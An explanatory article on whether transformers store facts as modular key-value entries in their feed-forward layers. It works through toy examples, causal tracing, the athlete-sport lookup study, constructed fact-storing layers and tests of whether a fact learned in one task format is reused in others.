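# Whether stored facts in transformers behave as modular key-value entries

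## What would make a stored fact a modular key-value entry?

Language models are neural networks that learn facts as they are trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. Given "The capital of France is", a model continues with "Paris". The information is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a separate database. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. According to a common account, transformers recall facts through one component, the feed-forward layer, which works as a lookup table that takes in a subject and returns an attribute.

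The comparison with a table also suggests that different computations can use the same entry. When somebody corrects an address book, everyone who opens it afterwards finds the new address, whatever they want it for. A transformer could perform lookups without having this property. Its stored facts might be links that work only when a certain name appears as the cue, in the role it had during training. So besides showing that lookups happen, we have to ask which other computations can use what they retrieve.

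### Tokens, layers and fact triplets

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding vector. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can take in information from the vector at "France". The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately.

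Neither part overwrites the vector. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, write the passage through one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

X′ = X + Attention(X)

X″ = X′ + MLP(X′)

So the vector at each position is a running sum. What a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, and no layer can use what later layers add. The model computes its next token from the final sum.

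Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). To recall the fact, the network has to combine the subject and the relation to produce the object.

### Keys and values

The table reading of the feed-forward layer rests on a formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, give it as follows, leaving out the bias terms:

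FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector of d numbers at one position. K and V are weight matrices with the same number of rows, each d numbers long. The function f is a simple non-linear one such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

The layer first takes the dot product of x with every row of K, which measures how well x matches that row. The ReLU silences the rows with a negative result. The numbers that survive, the coefficients, then multiply the corresponding rows of V, and the layer adds up the results. Written row by row, with kᵢ and vᵢ for the i-th rows of the two matrices, the same formula is:

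FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Row i of K determines when the pair activates and row i of V determines what it does, so the first can be called a key, the second a value, and the pair a key-value entry. Transformers have room for many such entries. The model that Geva and colleagues examined has 16 layers with 4,096 pairs in each, and feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

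Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that the formula is nearly the same as that of an earlier device, the neural memory. The difference is f, which in a neural memory is a softmax. The softmax makes the coefficients sum to one, so a neural memory always returns some blend of its values, whereas a ReLU layer can return nothing, or several values at full strength.

The row-by-row formula is algebra and holds for any layer of this shape, even one with random weights. It therefore shows that the layer has the form of a table, but not that any row stands for a fact. Experiments are needed to establish how rows match facts, and the match cannot be simple, because a typical input activates hundreds of rows in a layer at once.

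### Ana and Ben

A small example shows what a table of this form can and cannot do. Take vectors with four dimensions, which stand for Ana, Ben, spouse and birthplace. The vector (1,0,1,0) then poses the question "Ana, spouse". The layer holds two entries:

- Entry 1 stores the fact that Ana's spouse is Ben. Its key is (1,0,1,0) and its value stands for Ben.
- Entry 2 stores the fact that Ben's birthplace is Oslo. Its key is (0,1,0,1) and its value stands for Oslo, in an extra dimension that the questions leave at zero.

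Each key has a bias of −1, so the layer subtracts 1 from every dot product before it applies the ReLU.

| Question | Vector | Coefficient of entry 1 | Coefficient of entry 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, spouse | (1,0,1,0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1, so 0 | Ben |
| Ben, birthplace | (0,1,0,1) | 0 − 1 = −1, so 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Oslo |
| Ben, spouse | (0,1,1,0) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | nothing |

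The bias ensures that each entry activates only when both of its conditions are met. Without it, "Ben, spouse" would half-match both keys and the layer would return a mixture of Ben and Oslo.

With it, "Ben, spouse" returns nothing, even though marriage is symmetric and the table contains the information that Ana and Ben are married. An engineer with access to the weights could search the values for Ben and read the key beside it. The network cannot do this because it computes only from keys to values. It would need a third entry, with the key (0,1,1,0) and a value that stands for Ana, to answer the query.

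An ordinary key-value table is therefore one-directional. It would produce the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall A when given B, although people often cite this failure as evidence that models do not store facts as a database would. The curse does count against the more demanding idea that models store facts as declarative units, which a model can read from either end, answer questions about in any form and combine with other facts. A model could lack declarative units and still use key-value storage.

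### Chaining two entries

A two-hop question, such as "Where was Ana's spouse born?", needs two facts in sequence. If Ana's spouse is Ben, he is the bridge entity, the middle entity that the question never names. A model could write "Ana's spouse is Ben" before answering, which is a small chain of thought. In the harder case, called latent composition, the network combines the facts internally and writes only the answer.

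The vector (1,0,1,1) represents the question, with Ana, spouse and birthplace all present. Entry 1 has a dot product of 2 and a coefficient of 1, so it fires. If its value is (0,1,0,0), the same vector that represents Ben in an input, the layer adds this to the running sum, which becomes (1,1,1,1). If entry 2 is in a later layer, its key now matches both Ben and birthplace, its coefficient is also 2 − 1 = 1, and the output is Oslo.

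The model can fail the two-hop question in two ways even though both facts are in its weights. First, entry 1 might write Ben in the wrong format, using a separate dimension that the top of the network turns into the word "Ben" but that no key reads. The model would still answer "Who is Ana's spouse?" correctly, but on the two-hop question entry 2's key would match only birthplace, so its coefficient would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the chain would stop. Second, the entries might be in the wrong layers. If both are in the same layer, the layer computes their coefficients from the same input, which doesn't yet contain Ben, so entry 2's coefficient is again 0. The same happens if entry 2 is in a lower layer than entry 1.

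(The toy also cheats a little. Its vector does not record which relation comes first, so an entry for Ana's own birthplace would fire as well. A real network has to keep the two steps apart, and attention can help by holding them at separate positions.)

Both conditions have counterparts in trained networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on invented facts and found that successful chaining coincided with the bridge entity having the same internal representation whichever first fact had produced it. Where chaining failed, the lower layers had formed that representation correctly, but the upper layers had not learned to use it as the input to the second fact. The related-work section of *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an extra training objective aimed at the format, which maps each bridge entity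 to itself so that its representation as an output aligns with its representation as an input.

The condition on layers also conflicts with the idea of a modular entry, which is a key-value entry stored once that every computation needing the fact can use. In an ordinary transformer, an entry in layer 5 can use the output of entries in earlier layers and pass its own output to entries in later ones, but a chain that reaches the bridge entity only in layer 8 cannot use that entry. Ravfogel and colleagues construct a transformer that answers k-hop questions from a key-value table by giving it k layers and putting a lookup table for all subjects and relations in each. Trained models need not follow this construction, but it shows that a plain table needs copies of its entries in multiple layers to support latent chaining.

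A network can avoid storing duplicate copies of a fact by running the same layers twice, as Zhang and colleagues made theirs do, so that one set of entries serves both hops. The model can also write out the intermediate step. Once "Ben" is in the text, the network processes it from the first layer as an ordinary token, so every layer can use it. But for latent composition in a standard transformer, storing a fact only once makes it harder for every computation to use it. A fair test should therefore check whether learning a fact in one setting is enough for a model to use it in the others, rather than require a single physical copy.

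### Propositional modularity

Philosophers debated a closely related question long before transformers. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether neural networks could contain anything like beliefs as ordinarily understood. They held that people ordinarily think of beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and behaviour. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity and distinguished it from Jerry Fodor's modularity, which concerns whole faculties of the mind such as vision.

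Functional discreteness is the part that matters here, and their examples give two tests for it. The first is whether someone can gain or lose a belief by itself. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is whether a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying. He knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed and that the train the butler claims to have taken is out of service. Either belief would support the inference, but there is a fact about which one Clouseau used.

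The table of Ana and Ben passes both tests. Deleting entry 1 removes Ana's spouse from the network but leaves Ben's birthplace intact. Entry 1 also has a coefficient of zero when the question is about Ben's birthplace.

Ramsey and colleagues thought that many neural networks would not store facts modularly. They trained a tiny one, Network A, with only four hidden units, to judge sixteen propositions such as "Dogs have fur". They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of Network B corresponded to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such networks might contain a hidden discrete encoding, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on whoever claimed it existed. The key-value account of feed-forward layers can be seen as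 an attempt to meet that burden for transformers. It starts from a better position, because four hidden units are too few to give each of sixteen propositions its own entry, while a layer with thousands of rows has room to do so.

A discrete entry need not be a single row, however. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that a state can be functionally discrete without a discrete structure underneath. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one item with a distinct effect, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a fact might be scattered over many rows and several layers and still be gained or lost as a unit, so finding that a fact is spread out does not by itself refute modular entries.

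Functional discreteness is also not enough to make a stored fact a modular entry. A model could have two separate entries for Ana's spouse, one for completing sentences and another for answering multiple-choice questions. An experimenter could delete either without affecting the other, so both are discrete. But neither is modular, because neither is used in every computation that needs the fact. Modularity here means discreteness plus reuse, and most of the dispute is about reuse.

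### Where a fact is and how a model reaches it

Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish storage, which concerns the weights that hold the information, from access, the computation that applies it to a particular question. Ramsey and colleagues made a similar distinction when they refused to identify beliefs with patterns of activation. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a pattern of activation exists only while the network processes the relevant input. In a transformer, the rows of K and V persist across inputs, while the coefficients last for only one forward pass.

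A wrong answer does not show that a fact is absent, because the model may store the fact without being able to access it. In the Ana and Ben table, the marriage is stored even though looking up "Ben, spouse" returns nothing. When the two-hop question fails because both entries share a layer, the model has stored both facts but cannot access one of them when the question requires it.

A model that correctly names Ana's spouse in two different formats may be using one shared entry, or it may have learned a separate copy of the fact for each format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) make this point in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* about their own tests, which track when a model first gives the same fact in different task formats. Correct answers in several formats are therefore consistent with a shared store but don't prove that there is one. If the model gives the fact in one format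 but not in another, that is more direct evidence against a shared store, provided that the model can handle the second format in general. Otherwise, a model that is simply bad at multiple choice would seem to have fragmented knowledge.

### Three views and what they predict

On the first view, facts are modular entries. Elhelo and colleagues borrow the idea of a "single source of truth" from databases, where every query about a fact draws on the same source. The request form (the wording or task format used to ask for the fact) should then make no difference once the model is competent at that form.

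On another view, facts are entity-bound associations, which the model recalls when a particular entity appears as the cue, in the role it had in training. These associations can still be retrieved by lookup. In the version of the Ana and Ben example where entry 1 writes Ben in a format that no key can read, entry 1 is a key-value entry, and it is also an association that leads only from Ana to the word "Ben". People who hold the two views can therefore agree about the mechanism and disagree about which computations in the model can use the stored fact.

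In the remaining view, proposed by Ravfogel and colleagues, the vector for an entity can itself contain the entity's attributes, added together. Ana's vector would include one component for her spouse and another for her birthplace. The feed-forward layer then acts as a selector that, given "spouse", extracts the spouse component from any person's vector. With N subjects and R relations, a key-value table needs a number of entries that grows with N × R. The selector can stay small because the entity vectors hold the facts, and the dimension of those vectors need grow only with R × log N.

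| Test | Modular entries | Entity-bound associations | Geometry of entity representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request form | A fact known in one form is available in every form the model can handle | Recall can fail when the form changes the cue or its role | Recall works if the entity's vector is in place and the selector recognises the relation |
| Reversed question | Fails unless another entry stores the reverse | Fails unless training also showed the reverse | Fails unless the other entity's vector holds the inverse relation |
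| Two-hop question | Works for any two known facts, if the formats match and a later layer can make the second lookup | Works mainly where training showed the second fact in that place in a chain | Works if the network recovers the bridge entity's own vector, or if the first entity's vector already holds the two-step answer |
| Edit to one fact | Every answer that depends on the fact changes | The edited cue and form change, and other routes keep the old answer | A change to the entity's vector changes the fact, while the selector can stay as it is |

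The row for reversed questions hardly separates the views, for the reason shown in the Ana and Ben table. Request forms and edits best distinguish modular entries from entity-bound associations. If facts are entity-bound, correcting a fact in one format may leave it unchanged in others. Elhelo and colleagues point out this risk both for editing and for attempts to make a model forget.

Failure on a two-hop question is harder to interpret because it could come from an entity-bound association or from a modular entry stored in the wrong layer. If the model answers the same question correctly with a written chain of thought, both explanations remain possible, because writing down the bridge entity fixes the layer problem and also supplies the cue that an entity-bound association needs.

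The geometric view is hard to distinguish from the others in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues prove their results for entity vectors that enter at the bottom of the network, and they acknowledge that in real models the structure may emerge only at intermediate layers. Earlier layers would then have to build it. These could be feed-forward layers that work as key-value tables, writing Ana's attributes into her vector for a selector higher up to read. The facts would then be in a table at some layers and in the geometry of the entity's representation at others.

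## What evidence suggests that feed-forward layers look facts up?

The key-value formula holds even for random weights, so evidence for lookup must come from what trained layers do. Most of that evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2023, which are small by today's standards, but researchers have repeated some of the findings on newer models. Much less of the evidence bears on whether other computations can use what a lookup retrieves.

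### What keys respond to and values promote

Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence prefixes that gave it the highest coefficient. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average.

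Some keys responded to wording and others to meaning. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to passages about TV shows. Patterns of wording dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns of meaning became more common in the layers above.

Geva and colleagues read each value by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which turns vectors into words, to rank every token in the vocabulary. If an entry works as a direct lookup of the next word, the top-ranked token should be the one that came next in the passage that triggered the key most strongly. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, and the rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link between keys and values is real, but the top token still did not match for more than 96% of entries. The values in the lower layers may be in a format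 that the output matrix cannot decode.

Even the good matches are mostly not facts in the sense of a triplet. For example, one value in layer 15 promoted "part", and its key responded to passages such as "owing in large", which reflects a common English phrase. A single entry also seldom determines a layer's output. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it. The study therefore gives good evidence that rows pair input patterns with outputs, but weak evidence that a row holds a fact. It provides no evidence about reuse, because it did not test the same information in two ways.

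Newer models look similar at this level. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) examined five models, including versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found the raw key-value pairs about as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into readable parts. Some of the scores should be read with caution, though. In a test of whether a few features reveal a property such as sentiment, the pairs in Llama 3.1 scored 0.876, but those in a transformer with random weights scored 0.837.

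### Causal tracing

Reading the weights row by row does not show which of them the model uses to answer a given question. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, intervened in the model while it ran. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

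1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. The model loses information about what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

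Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

P is the probability of the correct answer. The total effect is how much the noise lowers P, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single vector reverses that drop. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows where the model carries the information needed for the answer.

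Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half. When they restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately at that position, feed-forward recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at a second site, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where one would expect strong effects because the model produces its answer there.

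A restored vector is a running sum, so it might already contain the information needed for the answer, or later layers might still have to process it. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration with the feed-forward outputs at that position frozen at their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, whereas vectors restored higher up kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no such difference. The middle feed-forward layers therefore convert the subject's name into something the answer depends on and are not needed after that, as we would expect if they look facts up.

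*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four masked diffusion models, a newer type that fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token. In these models too, feed-forward layers account for most of the effect at the subject's last token.

Causal tracing by itself provides little evidence about reuse, since each trace follows one question. But the position of the early site suggests that the lookup should be reusable across relations, at least when the text names the subject first. GPT-2 XL processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so at the end of "The Space Needle" it has no access to the words "is in downtown". The feed-forward layers there retrieve information before the model has any indication of whether the question concerns the tower's city, architect or height. The key is the subject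 alone, rather than a person and a relation together as in the table of Ana and Ben, so the output has to serve whatever question comes next.

Meng and colleagues went further and proposed that each middle layer adds some memorised properties of the subject, that attention copies the sum to the end of the prompt, and that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. They tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer. The choice of layer may make no difference to a one-step question, but it does matter when the model has to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

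### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens between the lookup and the answer by blocking attention between chosen positions at different depths to see where this makes the prediction worse.

The sequence they found starts with subject enrichment. Early feed-forward layers add to the vector at the subject's last token until it encodes many of the subject's attributes. For the Space Needle, these might include Seattle, towers and tourism. Information about the relation then travels from "is in downtown" to the final position. Finally, attention at that position uses the relation to copy the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

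Of the findings from pretrained models discussed here, this one gives the most support to reuse. One enriched vector can supply the answers to many questions about the Space Needle, so the network does not need a separate lookup for each. However, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that extract the answers often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so part of what the model needs to recall a fact may lie outside the feed-forward layers.

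Early layers enrich a subject's vector with its attributes at the position where the text names the subject. If Ana's spouse is Ben, the question "Where was Ana's spouse born?" doesn't name him, so the early layers never process his name. By the time the network identifies Ben as the spouse, the layers that would have enriched his vector have already run. A model could therefore reuse Ben's attributes across direct questions about him and still be unable to retrieve them in a two-hop question.

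### Athletes and their sports

In the 2023 series of posts *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how the enrichment step operates. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, it could reduce the lookup to five consecutive feed-forward layers. The input to these layers is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the sport can be read from their output with a simple linear formula. The team extracted this smaller network from the pretrained model without retraining it, and it named the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

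The lookup cannot be linear. In a linear network, an athlete's basketball score would be one number for the first name plus another for the surname, and it would follow that:

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Both sides contain the same four numbers. If the two real players score highly, at least one of the two invented names must score highly as well. To avoid this, the network has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together without responding to either half. If each name counts as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, a single neuron, meaning one key-value row, can do this with the same bias of −1 as in the table of Ana and Ben:

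ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

The team tested whether the layers consist of many such neurons working in parallel, each responding to several athletes, with the errors cancelling out across neurons. If so, the five layers should not depend on one another, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. To check this, the team took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, removed neurons one at a time and compared the effects. For almost every pair of facts, the neurons that mattered for one were hardly related to those that mattered for the other. The only moderate match was between two years, 1984 for his NBA draft and 1992 for his Olympic appearance.

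The results contradict the strict form of another idea, that the earlier layers scramble each full name into a distinctive code and the later layers look the code up. If that were right, the sport should be unreadable from the vector until the lookup begins, but it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. Even the unprocessed names allowed about 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The early layers did largely break up the linear structure of the names, so a looser version may still be right.

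The closest example to a readable entry was a neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron represented a category rather than an individual player, and it also responded to unrelated text such as the heading "External Links".

The researchers say they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Part of the difficulty is that knowing Tim Duncan's sport is almost no help in guessing George Brett's, so the network has to memorise the pairs one by one, and little in training pushes it to arrange them in a way people can follow. The study is still strong evidence that feed-forward layers perform lookup, because it isolated layers from a pretrained model that map names to attributes, but it is also evidence against the assumption that each row is an entry.

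The result for Michael Jordan fits the idea that facts are functionally discrete, since damaging one fact need not damage another. The team warned that removing single neurons is an imperfect test, because other neurons may compensate. The experiment also did not test whether the model reuses a stored fact across different questions, because it compared different facts about Jordan rather than different questions about one fact.

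### Building a fact-storing layer by hand

Another reason a trained layer would not give each fact its own row is that doing so wastes space. Suppose a layer has to link each of F keys to one of F values. There are F^F ways to do this, so recording the correct one takes log₂(F^F) = F log₂ F bits. For 1,000 facts that is about 10,000 bits, or ten per fact. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log F. A separate row for each fact takes far more space than this, since a key and its value take up 2,048 numbers in the model that Geva and colleagues examined.

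Trained language models do much better than that. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, cite several measurements in which the number of facts grew with model size at the theoretically optimal rate. To find out how a feed-forward layer could achieve this, they calculated suitable weights directly. Their construction turns each key into a short code, whose length grows only with log F, and then expands the code into the value.

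Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. It uses the gated form of the feed-forward layer, common in current models, in which two matrices process the input and the layer multiplies their results number by number (⊙):

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

MLP(x) = B φ(x)

A and G contain random numbers, and all the facts go into B. If kᵢ and vᵢ are now the key and value of the i-th fact, rather than rows of the weight matrices, then:

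B = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

A query q therefore returns:

MLP(q) = Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(q)) ≈ Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)²

The layer returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the squared similarity between its key and the query q. If q is one of the stored keys, the right value gets a weight of about 1 and the others get small weights. The others add up to noise called cross-talk, which grows with √(F log F / md) for F stored facts, m hidden units and vectors of length d. The answer stays correct as long as the cross-talk is weaker than the right value's contribution, so the number of parameters, which is proportional to md, has to grow only as F log F, the minimum rate.

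That result assumes that keys and values are spread evenly across all directions. When they cluster, as they do in real models, the layer needs more parameters. Garcia and colleagues also give a refined version that fits the weights to the particular facts, but to store the same number of facts, it still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent, the usual method.

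The formula helps explain why reading rows can fail. Each fact is spread across the whole of B, so inspecting a single row would not reveal it. Yet each fact is also a separate term in a sum, vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ, and subtracting that term would delete the fact and leave the others in place, with slightly less cross-talk. The fact is therefore functionally discrete in Egan's sense.

### Swapping one layer for another

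The Stanford group (Dugan and colleagues) also put such layers inside transformers, which comes closer to a direct test of modularity than anything above. They made a feed-forward layer that stored a set of facts, froze it, and trained the rest of a one-layer transformer around it. The input was a string of meaningless tokens with one key among them, and the transformer had to produce the matching value. They then replaced the layer with one that stored different facts. With no further training, the transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time. If it had memorised the original facts elsewhere, it would have kept giving the old ones.

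In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to change the transformer in four ways before this worked. They made it share its embeddings with the inserted layer, froze the normalisation step before that layer, removed the residual connections (the additions that make each vector a running sum) and fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention could not change what it copied. They explain that the last two changes stop information from bypassing the layer and stop attention from storing the facts instead. They expect that later work can relax these constraints, but the current design rules out much of what could make facts non-modular in an ordinary transformer.

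Garcia and colleagues found that accessing stored facts reliably also requires the right value to win by a wide enough margin. Attention gives the layer a slightly noisy copy of each key. A layer can therefore store every fact correctly, returning the right value for each exact key, and still be of little use to the transformer if the margin is too narrow. In their experiments, accuracy inside the transformer lagged behind storage until the margin was well above zero.

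They also ran a more realistic test, with sentences about books and their authors. They changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a new layer and computed a score that combines whether the model outputs the changed facts, whether the other facts stay the same, and whether the changes carry over to paraphrased prompts. Swapping in layers trained by gradient descent to store the facts scored 0.999, against 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Layers built from the formula also scored above 0.98.

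The paraphrases test reuse as well as lookup, since the same stored fact has to work for several wordings. The test is narrow because every wording asks for a book's author and the researchers can only replace the whole layer. To change one author, they have to make a new layer that contains all the other facts too. A single layer also cannot chain two lookups, and Garcia and colleagues leave multi-hop recall to future work.

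A constructed layer shows what a feed-forward layer can do but doesn't establish what training produces. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, lists among the open problems how pretrained models store facts and how attention and feed-forward layers share the work in a model with many layers. In the Stanford experiments, the rest of the transformer had to learn to use a fixed store that was already in place. In ordinary training, all parts learn at the same time, and the training objective doesn't reward the model for keeping its facts in a replaceable part.

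## Does one stored entry answer every form of question about a fact?

If a model stores facts as modular entries, a fact it learns in one form of question should be available in every other form it can handle. Researchers have tested this by teaching models invented facts in one form and asking for them in another, and by looking for the parameters that each form depends on. The results seem to conflict, partly because it is hard to tell whether a model has stored a fact twice or is retrieving the same copy in two ways.

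### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small transformers on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

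Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A larger model trained on the text for 1,350 passes did no better. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead used five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read a person's employer from the model's vectors as it processed a biography. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifiers were correct about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer. In models trained on varied biographies, they were almost always correct when the model had read little more than the name and none of the person's attributes.

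In key-value terms, the first kind of model's key for Anya's employer was the series of facts that came before it, something like "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied at MIT", rather than her name. A question that gives only her name doesn't match that key. Shuffling the sentences changes which facts come before the employer, so the name becomes the only reliable cue.

Varied biographies of some people also improved the models' accuracy on people who had only one biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five biographies each, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the text about that group had not changed. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The models had apparently learned to store biographical facts under names, and did so for everyone.

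The success with varied text is evidence for reuse, since the models had never seen a question about the people in the test. But the models were small and trained on one kind of document, and the experiment did not compare many forms of request.

### Tracking the same fact across six tasks

Elhelo and colleagues looked for reuse in OLMo-3-7B, a large model trained on ordinary text. They took 230 real facts, such as capitals and the instruments musicians play, and asked for each in six ways: completing a plain sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four, choosing the wrong answer from two, and judging whether a statement is true. They repeated this at 105 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in its training.

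Suppose that the model can complete "The capital of France is" by checkpoint 10 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 12. If both tasks use one stored fact, the model should pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 12. In general, for a fact f and a task t:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other tasks), E(t))

Elhelo and colleagues use the term co-emergence for a predicted relation between three checkpoints: the first at which the model reliably gives a fact in a particular task, the first at which it does so in any other task, and the one at which it becomes competent at the particular task. Of the 1,031 pairs of fact and task that could test the prediction, 47.9% violated it. The rate was 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

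Not all of the violations show separate storage. The model counts as competent at a task once it reliably gives a quarter of the task's facts, so up to three-quarters may still be unreliable at that checkpoint. Any of these unreliable facts that the model already knows in another task counts as a violation, even if the model learns to give it in the new task one checkpoint later. The violation rate is also less stable in the larger model, where a stricter cutoff for "reliably" lowers it to 33.5%, measured on fewer pairs.

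A second test avoids these cutoffs. It splits the log-probability of the correct answer into separate contributions:

log p = average + fact + task + (fact × task) + wording

The fact × task interaction term captures cases where a fact is easier or harder in a particular task than the separate fact and task terms predict. If some facts were just better known and some tasks just harder, those two terms should be enough, with no interaction between them. But the interaction was significant at every checkpoint and grew during training, reaching 23% of the variance in the final model. The fact term accounted for 35%, the task term for 3%, and differences between wordings of the same task for 39%.

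An interaction of this kind can arise without separate storage, though. For example, a harder task might lower the probability of a well-known fact from 98% to 88% and that of a weaker fact from 50% to 12%. The second drop is far larger in log-probability, so it would count as an interaction in the test. But a model can produce all four numbers by giving each fact a single strength and each task a single difficulty, then combining them on a logistic curve, which flattens out near 100%. The test therefore rejects a simple additive model of shared storage but doesn't rule out other versions.

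### Searching for the parameters behind one fact in one task

Elhelo and colleagues then looked inside trained models. They adapted a method from Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, who searched versions of GPT-2 for small sets of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts. The search trains a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts to remove, by gradient descent. In one comparison, removing the marked weights raised the model's perplexity on the chosen facts by 591 on average, against 24 for the same number of random weights. (Perplexity rises as the model gives the correct word a lower probability.)

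In the newer study, each mask covers feed-forward neurons and attention heads, and targets one fact in one task, such as France's capital as an open question. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L(necessary) + L(sufficient) + L(specific) + β L(sparse)

- The necessity term rewards a mask if removing the marked parts reduces the model to chance on the target.
- For the sufficiency term, the researchers replace "France" in the question with meaningless characters. They then copy in the activity of the marked parts from a run on the intact question. The term rewards the mask if this restores the answer.
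- The specificity term penalises any effect on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task.
- The sparsity term keeps the marked set small.

The models already gave these facts reliably in every task. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing the marked parts reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the task, and changed no other result by more than 8%. Copying the activity of those parts into the damaged question recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model searched with masks, removal reduced accuracy on the target by 10% to 93% and changed other results by at most 2%. These tests used wordings and facts that the mask training had not included.

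Elhelo and colleagues at first required that masks for the same fact share no parts. When they removed this requirement, the masks still hardly overlapped. For two tasks, about 5% of the neurons that appeared in either mask appeared in both, compared with 0.4% for randomly chosen sets.

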